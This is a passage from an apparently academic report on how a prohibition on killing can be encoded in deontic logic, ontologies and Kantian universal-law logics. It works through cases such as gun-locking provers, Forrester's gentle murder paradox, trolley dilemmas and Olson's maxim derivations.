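Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, arrange the rules in this way. They propose guns that lock when a program proves that firing would be wrong, so they needed a formal account of why killing is wrong. On their account, killing a person is wrong because it removes any chance that person has of reaching their goals. This resembles Marquis's view that killing takes away a valuable future, but goals are easier to formalize than value.

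The central predicate, `Prev(x,y,g,a,t)`, means that x prevents y from achieving goal g by doing a at time t. It has four parts:

1. x knows that y desires g and intends to achieve it.
2. x knows that y intends an act that will achieve g unless x blocks it.
3. x knows that doing a will block it.
4. x does a.

The program forbids preventing another human from achieving his or her goals unless double effect overrides the ban. In the first simulation, a man is about to shoot innocent people. ShadowProver showed in less than a second that the gun must lock, since it could prove the prohibition but not an override. In the second, police officers shoot the attacker, killing one person to save four officers. The prover took 3 seconds to show that their guns must not lock.

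The references to knowledge exclude the driver whose brakes fail, because she does not know that she will block anyone's goals. They also exclude killings that the rule should cover. A newborn baby has no plans for a killer to know about, and a sniper who fires at a stranger may know nothing of the stranger's goals beyond a general wish to go on living.

The ban is also too broad. Ann prevents Bob from achieving a goal if she buys the last ticket knowing that he wants it. The lock, too, prevents the gunman from achieving his goal, so under the ban it would need an override. Bringsjord and colleagues give a narrower version in words, which prohibits depriving an innocent person of the ability to pursue *any* goals. That version handles both cases, but it requires a definition of innocence, which reopens the dispute about the falling man and the mistaken defender.

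The police case also departs from Aquinas. He allowed officers to intend an attacker's death for the public good, whereas F3b forbids anyone to do so. The program must therefore establish that the officers intend only to stop the gunman. Bringsjord and colleagues accept that a guarding system would have to be able to learn people's intentions, which is a demanding requirement for a gun.

### Objections to double effect

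Thomson argues that a person's intention does not affect what he may do. Suppose a pilot wants to know whether he may bomb an arms factory next to a children's hospital. It would be odd to tell him to look inward to find out whether he would be aiming at the factory or the children. Or suppose a man gives his dying wife what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure. He is a bad man, but he may give it to her, because she needs it to live.

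A defender of the doctrine can answer that an intention guides what someone does next. If Bob drops the knife, Ann will stop shooting if she intends only to save herself, but not if she intends his death. Thomson could reply that the later shots are wrong because they are unnecessary, whatever Ann intends. This reply seems right for a rule that judges each act by itself. Intention is more useful for choosing between plans, since a plan that aims at Bob's death includes those later shots from the start.

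Critics also point out that intentions are easy to redescribe. If Ann shoots Bob in the head, she can say that she meant only to stop him and that his death was a side effect. Whoever encodes her intention as "Bob stops" instead of "Bob dies" settles the verdict before the prover runs. Warren Quinn responded by shifting the emphasis from intending harm to whether the agent deliberately involves the victims to further a purpose through their involvement. This test covers a man who pushes someone in front of a trolley and says he wanted only a heavy object there. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it also seems to apply to killing an attacker with overwhelming force. Quinn held only that such acts need a stronger justification, so self-defence could still be permissible, but double effect would no longer explain why.

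There is also evidence, from Joshua Knobe, that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. Most people would say that a bystander who diverts a trolley to save five people foresees one person's death but does not intend it. If he diverts it to spare a rare wildflower, they may well say that he intended the death. A program that relies on human labels for intention could therefore be treating moral verdicts as data about intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord partly avoid this by deriving the intention from the agent's duties and beliefs or, for planning software, from its stated goal. They concede that nobody can check a system whose intentions are hidden.

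### Rules of engagement

Armed forces already write conditions for the use of force in their rules of engagement. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) adapts these rules for robots such as unmanned ships. A mission is a chart of goals. At each goal, the robot can succeed, fail for good, or recognize that going on would violate an ethical constraint. The third outcome has its own arrow in the chart, so the robot can move to a different goal.

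The Mission Execution Ontology is written in OWL, a web language based on description logic. Its developers had tried the programming language Prolog but rejected it because proofs might never finish. The ontology's two main relations are `canExecute`, which links a vehicle to a goal it can complete, and `canIdentify`, which links a vehicle to a constraint whose violation it can recognize in advance. A program can then prove that a mission contains no course of action in which a robot breaks a constraint.

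OWL caused two difficulties. It assumes that some facts are unknown, so a restriction meant as a check sometimes led the program to infer a new entity that satisfied it. It also allows two names for one thing, so the program sometimes merged entities that the designers meant to be distinct, much as a prover might infer that Ann is Bob. Brutzman and colleagues were exploring SHACL, another web language, as a remedy.

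The proofs assume that `canIdentify` is true. The ontology does not define what counts as an imminent violation, which is left to text and diagrams for developers and commanders. In terms of (12), the ontology includes SD but not the conditions within SD. A constraint can, however, require the robot to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force. If a small boat speeds towards the ship, the commander must then judge whether the boat is attacking and whether a warning shot would be enough.

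## When the rule is broken or every option breaks it

Suppose Ann kills Bob and no exception applies. A program with rule (8) can report the violation, but it can't derive what she should do next, and some of what it can derive is perverse. The logic bases Ann's duties on ideal worlds, where she doesn't kill Bob, so it forbids anything that entails killing him. "Ann truthfully confesses to killing Bob" entails "Ann kills Bob", so the prohibition on killing also forbids her to confess truthfully.

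A contrary-to-duty rule specifies what people should do once they have broken another rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples, such as the duty to apologize to a friend one has hurt or to pay a fine on a late library book. Most people neglect their duties from time to time, and what they do afterwards still matters. A prohibition on killing should come with at least the duties to stop an attack already under way, call for help and compensate the victim's family.

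### Gentle murder

James Forrester showed in 1984 how hard it is to write such a rule. He imagined a legal system that forbids all murder but treats violent murder as worse than gentle murder, so that anyone who does murder ought to do it gently. Here is the argument for Ann and Bob, where K means that Ann kills Bob with no exception to cover her, and G means that she does so gently:

```
1.  O¬K         the prohibition
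2.  K → O G     the contrary-to-duty rule
3.  K           what Ann in fact does
4.  O G         from 2 and 3
5.  G → K       a gentle killing is a killing
6.  O K         from 4 and 5, by closure under entailment
7.  ¬O¬K        from 6, by principle D
```

Line 7 contradicts line 1. Line 6 is a problem even without the contradiction, because it means that Ann, by killing Bob, has acquired a duty to kill him. The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda called this the deepest paradox of deontic logic, and according to *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (Joaquin, 2023), there is still no consensus on how to solve it.

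SUMO is also vulnerable to the paradox because its early file includes closure as an axiom. The Naval Postgraduate School's list of SUMO files from July 2026 includes one named `GentleM.kif`, which may be short for "gentle murder".

Forrester instead wrote the second premise as O(K → G) and added the principle that O(p → q) and p together give Oq. Joaquin counts this among the standard principles of deontic logic, but the system in this report's first section leaves it out for good reason. If Ann does not kill Bob, then "if Ann kills Bob, q" is true whatever q is, so by closure the ban O¬K entails O(K → q) for every q. With Forrester's added principle, everything would become obligatory as soon as Ann killed Bob, including killing his neighbour.

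Without that principle, O(K → G) is harmless but adds nothing to the ban, which already implies it. The ban also implies "it ought to be that if Ann kills Bob, she does it violently". The version that needs a solution is K → OG.

### Which step to give up

Forrester suspected that closure was at fault. Without it, line 6 does not follow, but a ban on killing no longer implies a ban on killing by poison. Giving up closure also doesn't help Ann much, because lines 1 and 4 remain. Under them, she ought not to kill Bob and she ought to kill him gently, and she cannot do both.

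Sven Ove Hansson has developed a replacement for closure based on a ranking of better and worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if something is forbidden, so is anything worse. A ban on gentle killing would then cover violent killing because violent killing is worse, although neither entails the other. But an author would have to rank every way of killing before the program could determine which ones the ban covers.

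Joaquin, following Castañeda, questions what the operator applies to. On this view, a duty to act attaches to an imperative, such as "Ann, spare Bob", rather than to a description of Ann sparing him. Lines 1 and 2 are then badly formed, and closure fails for descriptions. Joaquin's counterexample to closure starts from the sentence "if Amanda's room is dirty, then Amanda cleans it". Closure would allow the absurd inference that if the room ought to be dirty, she ought to clean it.

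The example does not count against closure, because closure applies only when one sentence entails another, and "the room is dirty" does not entail "somebody cleans the room". Castañeda also allowed imperatives to entail one another. For example, "go and clean your room" entails "clean your room". By the same reasoning, "kill Bob gently" entails "kill Bob", so the paradox also arises for imperatives.

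A different reply keeps closure and moves the operator. Sinnott-Armstrong (1985), in *A Solution to Forrester's Paradox of Gentle Murder*, relies on the idea that actions are events, as in SUMO. The second premise can then demand that the killing be gentle without demanding the killing:

```
(15)  K → ∃e (Killing(e) ∧ agent(e,Ann) ∧ patient(e,Bob)
              ∧ O Gentle(e))
```

In formula (15), only `Gentle(e)` comes after O, and "this event is gentle" does not seem to entail that Ann kills anyone. But the formula requires e to be gentle in the ideal worlds, where Ann does not kill Bob. If an event can be gentle only where it occurs, and e is a killing of Bob by Ann wherever it occurs, then she kills him in every ideal world and the contradiction returns. Anyone who uses (15) has to allow that an event can be gentle without occurring, or that the event in which Ann killed Bob could have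 been something harmless.

The problem also arises without adverbs. In a puzzle Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. In standard deontic logic, the first two statements imply that he ought to tell them, and the last two imply that he ought not to.

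Writing both conditionals the same way, with O either in front of the whole conditional or just after the arrow, avoids the contradiction. But then one of the four statements follows from another, although in English they are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports near-universal agreement that an ordinary "if" combined with a one-place O cannot express a contrary-to-duty rule.

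### When a killing is settled

With the conditional operator from (11), the second premise becomes O(G|K), which is compatible with the ban O(¬K|⊤). The derivation of the paradox then fails at line 4, because O(G|K) and K do not together imply OG.

Under this solution, Ann can have a conditional duty whose condition is true and still never get an unconditional duty from it. It is then hard to see what the rule is for, since a program usually needs to determine what someone should do now. Supporters of the conditional operator therefore often allow the inference to an unconditional duty when the condition is settled, meaning that no one can still change it.

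The restriction gives sensible results about killing. If Ann is standing over Bob with a knife, she can still put it down, so the program's only instruction is not to kill him, with nothing about how to do it. If she has already given him a slow poison with no antidote, she can no longer prevent his death and can only decide whether to relieve his pain, so she ought to give him the painkillers.

If people have duties only to do what they can, it is also too late for Ann to have a duty not to kill Bob. A program that checked only her current duties would miss the violation, so the program has to record it when the death becomes settled. In many of these logics, whatever is settled also counts as obligatory. "Ann ought to kill Bob" is then true again, but only in the empty sense that "Ann ought to post a letter or not post it" is true.

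Carmo and Jones instead split the unconditional operator into one for ideal obligations and one for actual obligations, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Actual obligations are those that hold when whatever follows from people's decisions is treated as fixed. If Ann has decided to kill Bob, she has an ideal obligation to spare him and an actual obligation to kill him gently. The two obligations cannot contradict each other because they are expressed with different operators.

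The encyclopedia objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that Ann cannot follow both obligations if both are supposed to guide her. A more serious problem for a prohibition on killing is that the system lets Ann's resolve weaken the rule. Once she has made up her mind to kill Bob, her actual duty changes from sparing him to killing him gently. Most people would say that she ought to change her mind as long as she can.

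### Stopping, calling for help and paying

A duty to compensate can reproduce Forrester's paradox. "Ann compensates Bob's family for killing him" entails that she killed him. If the program derives that she ought to compensate them for killing him, closure makes it also derive a duty for her to kill Bob, as in line 6. A duty to confess or apologize truthfully has the same problem. Rules about making amends are more common than rules about gentle murder, and many of them describe the wrong they are meant to repair.

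The remedy is to describe the killing before the arrow and to put only the new act after O, much as Sinnott-Armstrong moved the killing out from behind the operator. Write `Breach(e,x,y)` for "e is a killing of y by x that rule (8) forbids":

```
(16)  ∀x∀y∀e (Breach(e,x,y) →
              Oₓ ∃c (Paying(c) ∧ agent(c,x)
                     ∧ recipient(c, estate(y))))
```

Paying Bob's estate does not entail that anyone killed him, so a duty to kill no longer follows by closure from the duty to pay. Ann has to pay only if she breached the prohibition, so she owes nothing if she killed Bob in self-defence.

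In standard deontic logic, however, (16) still leads to what logicians call the pragmatic oddity. If Ann ought not to kill Bob and ought to pay his estate, then in every ideal world she spares him and pays anyway. The Internet Encyclopedia's example is a person who ought to keep a promise and also to apologize for breaking it. Treating the killing as settled avoids the oddity, because by the time the payment is due, Ann has killed Bob in every future that is still open.

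The ban on killing can itself create a duty to call for help, without any contrary-to-duty rule. Suppose Ann has shot Bob and he will certainly die unless she calls an ambulance. If she does not call, she will have killed him, so the ban requires her to call as long as he might still live. For the same reason, it requires an attacker to stop halfway through a stabbing. The program needs to represent the futures still open to Ann, because a record of past events alone would show only that she has fired a gun and that Bob is alive.

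Once Bob is certain to die, the ban can no longer require her to call for help. A separate rule would have to require that, perhaps because a doctor could make his last hours easier.

### A trolley with no third option

So far Ann could have obeyed the rule and did not. Now suppose that she is driving a trolley whose brakes have failed. Bob is on the left track and his neighbour is on the right, and she cannot stop, warn them or leave the rails. Sitting still no longer helps her, because she will run someone over whatever she does. Here B means that Ann kills Bob, and N that she kills the neighbour:

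```
1.  O¬B          from the prohibition
2.  O¬N          from the prohibition
3.  O(B ∨ N)     there is no third option
4.  O B          from 2 and 3
5.  ¬O¬B         from 4, by principle D
```

Lines 1 and 5 contradict each other, and line 3 is the source of the problem. If the program had only a report that Ann will hit one of the two, then in standard deontic logic our world would be less than ideal and the ideal worlds would be free of runaway trolleys. But entering "there is no third option" as an axiom makes it true in every world in the model, including the ideal ones. No world then satisfies both bans, although D requires at least one ideal world.

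In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction in two steps. The program can derive both "Ann ought not to kill Bob" and its negation. From the first, it can derive "Ann ought not to kill Bob, or Bob owns the railway", where the second half could be any statement. The negation rules out the first half, so the program can conclude that Bob owns the railway.

Removing D does not solve the problem. The program would then accept both that Ann ought to kill Bob and that she ought not to. In any logic that keeps closure and lets duties combine, it follows that she ought to both kill him and not kill him. Since an impossibility entails everything, closure then makes everything obligatory, including derailing the trolley into a school. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this deontic explosion.

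### Denying the dilemma

One response is that Ann's duties only seem to conflict. Kant held that duties can never conflict, although the grounds for them can. On this view, Ann has a reason not to kill Bob and a reason not to kill the neighbour, but no duty to do the impossible. The easiest way to write this into the rule is to add another exception, for killings when every option would kill someone.

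If Bob were alone on the left track and five people were on the right, the clause would let Ann kill the five, so it should also require that no other option kill fewer people. A worse problem is that people can create such situations for themselves. In the earlier example, Ann set five traps and could disarm them only by killing Bob, so every option again makes her a killer. The clause would permit her to kill Bob because of her own earlier crime.

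Alan Donagan, who defended the consistency of common morality, accepted that people can create such a dilemma for themselves by doing wrong, but denied that an innocent person ever faces a real one. A rule-writer who agrees could withhold the exemption from anyone who is to blame for the situation. But then Ann, in the traps example, cannot obey all the bans that apply to her, and the program is inconsistent again. It needs a contrary-to-duty rule for her, such as "given that you will kill someone, kill as few people as possible".

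People who believe in real dilemmas often point to promises. Someone may promise one friend to attend a meeting and another friend to stay away from it. Both friends seem to have a claim, and neither claim cancels the other. This is decent evidence that D is false of promises. It is less clear that the trolley is the same kind of case, since Ann made no promises and may have maintained her brakes perfectly.

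Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that a conflict does not show that the rules are inconsistent. She counted a set of rules as consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world. Her example was a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. These rules conflict when someone plays a red ace against a black two. By her standard the prohibition on killing is consistent, because in some possible worlds nobody faces Ann's choice. She concluded that we also have a duty to arrange our lives, in Ann's case by having better brakes, so that such conflicts do not arise.

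### Ranking the duties

Ranking works when one duty is plainly weightier, as with Ross's trivial promise and serious accident, but neither Bob nor the neighbour has a stronger claim. A ranking could put one of them first only by using something like age or wealth, which is not part of the rule and which many people would find offensive as a reason. With equal priorities, Horty's default logic produces one stable set in which Ann spares Bob and another in which she spares the neighbour. If only what follows from both sets counts, she has a duty not to kill both of them. That is correct but doesn't settle which one to spare, so she can pick a track at random.

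Ranking therefore handles the trolley case better than its critics might expect, but it leaves out any sense that the person she hits had a claim she failed to meet.

### Keeping the conflict on record

Conflict-tolerant logics allow Ann to have both duties and are designed to keep the conflict from making everything obligatory. Some do not allow two duties to combine into one, others weaken closure, and a third group changes the logic of "not" so that a contradiction no longer implies everything.

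Each change can also block ordinary reasoning unrelated to the conflict. Suppose Ann ought to call the control room after the crash, and it ought to be that if she calls, she gives her location. Then she ought to give her location, whichever way she steers, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, all three approaches block this kind of inference. More recent systems called adaptive logics keep it by suspending the usual principles only for the duties that actually conflict.

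Robaldo and Pozzato (2024), in *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web*, propose an ontology that represents conflicts explicitly. In their opening example, people in a building are obligated to leave because of a fire inside and obligated not to leave because of a sandstorm outside. This situation can occur, and the people will have to break one of the obligations, which is a violation but not a contradiction. Standard deontic logic nevertheless treats the two obligations as contradictory, like "Yoof is a dog and Yoof is a cat".

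They take their definition of a conflict from the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen. Two norms conflict when both hold and obeying one means violating the other. Kelsen also counts a one-way conflict between a prohibition and a permission. If one rule forbids leaving the building and another permits it, leaving violates the prohibition, but staying doesn't violate the permission. The conflict between (6) and an added permission to kill in self-defence is also one-way. Standard deontic logic derived a contradiction from it, but a program using Kelsen's definition could report the one-way conflict and leave the author to fix the rule.

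A parking example comes closest to the trolley case. Drivers must pay £3 at the meter for their space, and the meter in Sketty, a district of Swansea, takes only cash. Then the government prohibits paying in cash. The two norms are compatible in most places, but the cash-only meter makes it physically impossible to obey both in Sketty. Likewise, the bans on killing Bob and on killing the neighbour are compatible until the brakes fail. In 2024 Robaldo and Pozzato concluded that a driver in Sketty should not be punished for the violation, but in a later version of the paper they say only that perhaps he should not be.

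The ontology is written in RDF, the standard format for exchanging data on the web. RDF stores knowledge as three-part statements and has no "not", and a statement missing from the data is treated as unknown rather than false. Robaldo and Pozzato therefore record that a statement is false by adding a description of it to the data, labelled "false". If the program finds the same statement both true and labelled false, a rule links the two records with a relation called `is-in-contradiction-with`.

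Nothing else follows from the link, because they left out the first of the two steps that made Bob the owner of the railway. That step is the rule in classical logic that lets one go from any true statement to "this statement or that one", whatever the second statement is. They also had a practical reason to omit it, since a program that applied the rule would keep generating useless alternatives until its memory was full.

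Robaldo and Pozzato criticize most conflict-tolerant logics for treating a conflict as just another consistent formula, which means a program cannot flag it. They want software to find conflicts in legislation so that lawmakers can remove them. That is a good use for the method, but Ann cannot wait for an amendment. Knowing that her duties conflict does not settle which way she should steer, so the program still needs a ranking or a random choice.

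The record does matter after the crash. Suppose Ann steers right and kills the neighbour. If the rule exempts unavoidable killings, she has committed no breach, so (16) does not apply and she owes the neighbour's estate nothing. If the program keeps both bans in force and records that she broke one, (16) requires her to pay. An author who prefers the exemption but thinks the family should be compensated has to write a separate rule, like the one that makes Feinberg's hiker pay for the furniture.

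## Deriving the prohibition from a universal principle

In every version of the rule so far, someone had to decide by hand which killings it covers. A program could instead derive which killings are wrong from one general moral principle and some ordinary facts. Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law looks suited to this because it doesn't refer to killing or any other particular act. Under this formula, people may act only on a maxim that they could at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is the principle someone acts on, such as "I will make a false promise to get money".

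Kant thought that willing a bad maxim as a universal law leads to a contradiction, but philosophers disagree about what kind. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, argues that the contradiction is practical. If everyone with the agent's purpose acted as the agent does, the act would stop achieving that purpose. For example, if everyone short of money made false promises to repay loans, lenders would stop believing such promises, and a false promise would no longer get anyone a loan. On a rival view, the contradiction is that the act would become impossible if everyone did it. This view works for false promises, because promising is a practice that can die out, but not for killing, which depends only on the laws of nature and remains possible however many people do it.

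### How the logic works

In April 2026, Taylor Olson's *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* turned the practical view into a system called the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. The system represents a maxim as `For(act, purpose)`. If an agent acts on a maxim, the logic implies that the agent does the act, that the agent wills the purpose, and that the act causes the purpose. Nobody can will both φ and ¬φ, and anyone who wills φ also wills everything φ entails.

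To universalize a maxim, the program replaces names with variables. It binds a variable with "for all" if the name was the agent's or appeared in the purpose, and with "there is" if the name appeared only in the act. If Karli makes a false promise to Jan to get travel money, the universal law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone.

The program then adds the assumption that Karli wills both her maxim and its universal law. If a contradiction follows from this and the background facts, the maxim is impermissible; otherwise, it is permissible.

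### Karli's plan

Karli wants a job and considers murdering Jan, the other candidate. Her maxim and its universal law are:

```
(17)  For(Does(karli, murder(jan)),
          HiredOver(karli, job, jan) ∧ SecurelyPoss(karli, job))

(18)  ∀x∀y∀j (Wills(x, HiredOver(x,j,y) ∧ SecurelyPoss(x,j))
              → Does(x, murder(y)))
```

Formula (18) means that all people who will to have a job securely, and to be hired for it over someone else, murder that person. Olson supplies two background facts:

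- **B1.** Murdering a rival gets someone a secure job only if nobody murders the murderer.
- **B2.** Someone else wills to be hired over Karli and to have her job securely.

The proof then runs as follows:

```
1.  Someone wills to be hired over Karli.         B2
2.  That person murders Karli.                    from 1 and (18)
3.  Murdering Jan does not get Karli
    a secure job.                                 from 2 and B1
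4.  Karli wills that murdering Jan does not
    get her a secure job.                         she wills (18); closure
5.  Karli wills that murdering Jan does
    get her a secure job.                         she wills (17); closure
```

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, so (17) is impermissible.

Olson calls B2 a strong assumption, but defends it by arguing that Karli can never be certain that nobody else is after her job. Jan almost certainly is. B1 is plausible only because Karli's purpose includes keeping the job. If she wanted only to beat Jan to the offer, the risk of someone murdering her a week later wouldn't affect her plan. The idea that her purpose includes keeping the job comes from Korsgaard, who argues that to want something is to want to be secure in having it. Kleingeld (2018), in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, doubts that such security is always part of a murderer's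 purpose.

The result is much narrower than (6) because it covers only one killer, one victim and one purpose. The same proof works for anyone else who would kill a rival for a job, given matching facts, but it does not apply if Karli kills Jan over an insult. The program also cannot drop the purpose and conclude simply that Karli may not kill Jan. This restriction is faithful to Kant, whose principle applies directly to maxims and only indirectly to actions, as Kleingeld's *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (2017) points out.

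In Olson's logic, a maxim is obligatory if doing the opposite for the same purpose is impermissible. Since it is impermissible for Karli to murder Jan to get the job, a program can derive the strange duty that Karli ought to spare Jan *in order to get the job*. Deriving the plain duty to spare Jan requires an additional rule that removes the purpose.

Missing facts are also more dangerous in the derivation than in a handwritten rule. Formula (6) forbids Karli to kill Jan whether or not anyone else wants the job. But if nobody enters B2, the derivation produces no contradiction and permits the murder.

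There is a further problem with time, because the logic has no dates. Suppose Karli fills in an application form in order to be hired, and the program's records state that she has not been hired. Call her maxim M:

```
1.  Karli is not hired.                     on record
2.  If M, then Karli is not hired.          from 1
3.  Karli wills that she is not hired.      she wills M; closure
4.  If M, then Karli is hired.              the act causes the purpose
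5.  Karli wills that she is hired.          she wills M; closure
```

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, so the derivation makes applying for the job as impermissible as murdering Jan. The murder proof also applies closure to facts on record, so banning that step would block that proof too. Adding dates to facts and purposes fixes the problem, because being unemployed on Monday is compatible with being hired on Friday. But Karli can then object that, if Jan is her only rival, she will kill Jan first and no rival will be left to murder her.

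### How finely to describe a maxim

Small changes of wording can reverse the verdict. Suppose Karli's purpose is to have the job securely, with no mention of Jan. Jan's name now occurs only in the act, so we generalize it with "there is" instead of "for all". The universal law becomes "everyone who wills to have a job securely murders someone". The victim need not be Karli, so line 2 of the murder proof fails and the maxim passes. An author who noticed this could restore the contradiction by adding the stronger fact that nobody has a secure job among so many murderers.

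The derivation also depends on how the act is described. In Olson's example, the murder is described as "karli destroys a collection of cells". This description is true, but a program would not connect it to B1, which is about murdering people. Olson accepts that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement, which the derivation was supposed to make unnecessary.

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, formalized the same principle with maxims of the form "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". People can tailor the circumstances so that a maxim passes the test. A man called John Doe could adopt the maxim of lying for easy money whenever his name is John Doe, and it would pass because hardly anyone else would be lying. Singh suggests admitting only morally relevant circumstances but leaves open how to identify them. Singh also found that some limits are needed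 for consistency, because the principle leads to a contradiction if it applies to maxims whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast".

Olson leaves circumstances out to prevent tailoring, but the purpose can still be tailored. Suppose Jan is left-handed and Karli is not. If Karli's purpose is to be hired over a left-handed rival, the universal law endangers only left-handed people, so Karli is safe.

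Leaving circumstances out of the maxim also makes self-defence hard to permit. Suppose Bob attacks Ann, and her maxim is to kill him in order to be safe. The universal law is then that people kill anyone they want to be safe from. Somebody surely wants to be safe from Ann and so kills her, which means her maxim fails. If the maxim can begin "when someone attacks me", it passes, because Ann attacks nobody. But "when someone is about to slap me, I will kill him to avoid the slap" also passes, provided Ann never slaps anyone. So the derivation doesn't supply the proportionality condition in (12). Korsgaard concedes that Kant's theory is least plausible when other people have already brought evil into the situation.

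Kantians have a good reply to tailoring. A maxim is the principle someone really acts on, and Karli would murder Jan whichever hand Jan wrote with, so handedness is not part of her maxim. Kleingeld suggests that people who kill for convenience usually have a much more general maxim, perhaps to put their own interests above everyone else's. This makes cheating harder in principle, but a program needs evidence of Karli's real maxim, and she has a strong reason to misreport it.

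### Leaving someone to die

Olson's logic can express an omission, as `¬Does(karli, rescue(jan))`, whereas SUMO had no event to represent one. Showing that an omission is wrong is harder. Suppose Karli's maxim is never to help anyone, so that she has time for leisure. If everyone followed it, she would still have her leisure, so the maxim would not defeat her purpose.

Olson therefore adds a rule that whoever wills anything is alive, and a fact that nobody stays alive without some help from others. If nobody helps anyone, Karli is dead. She therefore wills that she is dead by willing the universal law, and that she is alive by willing her own maxim. Kantians call this a contradiction in the will, as opposed to the contradiction in conception that Olson finds in the murder maxim.

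The resulting duty is only to help someone at some point. If Karli has once helped a neighbour carry a sofa, she has fulfilled it and may leave Jan to drown. A more specific maxim doesn't require her to rescue him either. If Karli leaves Jan in the water to get the job, the universal law is that people do not rescue their rivals, and she would lose the job under that law only if she needed rescuing herself. Rachels's Smith, who drowns his cousin for an inheritance, would probably fail the test because someone may want to kill him for an inheritance too, while Jones, who watches his cousin drown, would pass. Foot would also have treated the two differently, but not because Jones is less likely than Smith to become a victim of his own rule.

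### Killings that work even if everyone does them

Suppose Ann kills Bob for revenge. She wants him dead, and she doesn't have to survive to get what she wants, so a world where everyone killed for revenge would not defeat her purpose. Korsgaard admits that the practical view has difficulty here. Such a world might defeat Ann's wish to get away with the killing, but that is a separate purpose, and on this argument an avenger who didn't mind dying would do nothing wrong.

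Olson's rule about being alive offers a way to catch her. If someone wants revenge on Ann, then under the universal law that person kills her, so Ann wills both that she is dead and that she is alive. (Without dates, the same rule condemns every suicide, and every soldier who knowingly dies to save others, before any universalizing. Korsgaard's version does not catch suicide at all.)

But this is a contradiction in the will, which Kant links to duties that leave some latitude. The duty to help others, for example, doesn't require helping on every occasion. Barbara Herman asked whether the same reasoning would let people sometimes kill for convenience, even though they must not make it their policy. Kleingeld replies that the latitude belongs only to good maxims. A medical student studying for an exam in a remote place may go a week without helping anyone, but she keeps her principle of helping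 and would stop for an injured hiker. This latitude doesn't permit anyone to act even once on the principle of never helping, or of killing for convenience.

Kleingeld's reply succeeds against Herman's argument, and Olson's test gives the same result, since any contradiction makes a maxim impermissible. But Olson's account of the duties does not quite fit, because Olson describes a contradiction in the will as producing a duty to refrain "sometimes, and to some extent". An author writing the rule should omit that phrase for revenge killings.

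Killing for other people's benefit is harder to rule out. In Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, a student argues for killing a cruel old pawnbroker and giving her money to the poor. Korsgaard (2021), in *Mill, Kant, Griffiths, and Williams on Raskolnikov's Crime*, discusses Griffiths's attempt to find a practical contradiction. The student's broader aim is to make people happier, but if everyone killed the people they considered harmful, nobody would feel safe enough to be happy. This argument works only if the aim is general happiness, because killing the pawnbroker would still stop her from harming her customers even if everyone did the same.

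Korsgaard's deeper objection is that Griffiths's argument explains why a murder wrongs all of us, since we all need security, but not why it wrongs the victim in particular. *Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics* makes the related point that the unfairness of killing while everyone else refrains does not seem to be what makes it wrong. The proof about Karli doesn't explain the wrong to the victim either, because every line concerns her own prospects. The 2021 account by Bringsjord and colleagues does place the wrong in what happens to the victim, since it holds that killing takes away a person's chance of reaching any goals.

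Korsgaard prefers to start from Kant's claim that everyone has an innate right to freedom, and from his Formula of Humanity, which requires us to treat people as ends in themselves. *Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics* starts from Kant's later discussion of suicide and argues that killing fails to respect the body on which a person's rational agency depends. Either approach covers revenge killings and the pawnbroker case, and probably better explains why murder is wrong. But a program using either one would need a premise about the value of persons, and someone would have to decide which beings are persons.

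### Who "all agents" are

The universal law begins "for all agents", so it depends on who counts as an agent, just as the handwritten rule did. In Olson's logic, agents have wills, and anything that wills something is alive. If an author lists a company as an agent and records that it wills to expand, the program infers that the company is alive. Olson's background facts also state that all agents will to have time for leisure, which is implausible for a newborn baby.

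Leaving babies out would be worse, because the logic could not then represent them as murder victims. Even including them may not protect them. Korsgaard considers a mother who kills children that cry at night so that she can sleep. If every mother did this, babies would be in danger, but she would not, because she is no longer a baby. Singh answers that her own life would not be secure either, because her own mother might have killed her as a baby. This answer works only if the universal law was already in force when she was born. No such argument can protect a dog, because Karli never was one and never will be.

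### Recording the features of an act

An ontology can also describe the case without including the derivation. *ApplE* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2025) presents an ontology of applied ethics that records who acted, whom the act affected, the agent's intention, the consequences, and the ethical principles the act upheld or violated. Its agents include people, companies, animals and governments. In the main example, a doctor with good intentions prescribes thirty tablets of the opioid OxyContin to a teenager after dental surgery, and the patient becomes addicted.

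ApplE computes its verdicts from scores. For each consequence, a rule multiplies the scores for severity, utility and duration, then adds scores for the intention, a violated principle and an upheld one. If the total is below zero, the program labels the act morally wrong, as it does with the prescription.

The rule applies to each consequence separately and does not offset bad consequences with good ones. If Ann kills Bob in self-defence, his death alone could make the total negative, and her survival would not cancel the label. The rule also requires the act to uphold at least one principle, so a murder that upholds none would need a different rule. Aijaz and colleagues describe the verdicts as indicative and suggest combining the ontology with a learning model for hard cases.

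Olson's logic takes as input what Karli wants, whereas ApplE's scoring rule takes a score for how good or bad her intention is. Whoever enters that score has already made part of the moral judgement, but a reader can see the score and dispute it. In Olson's logic, a similar judgement may be hidden in the wording of a maxim.

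## Testing the encoded rule with theorem provers

Whether an author writes the ban on killing by hand or derives it from a principle, the result is a file of formulas in which mistakes are hard to find by reading. Software can check that the rule is consistent with the ontology, gives the intended verdict on a described case, and gives no unintended verdicts. Benzmüller and colleagues add that when a check fails, the author needs an explanation, such as a minimal set of conflicting norms.

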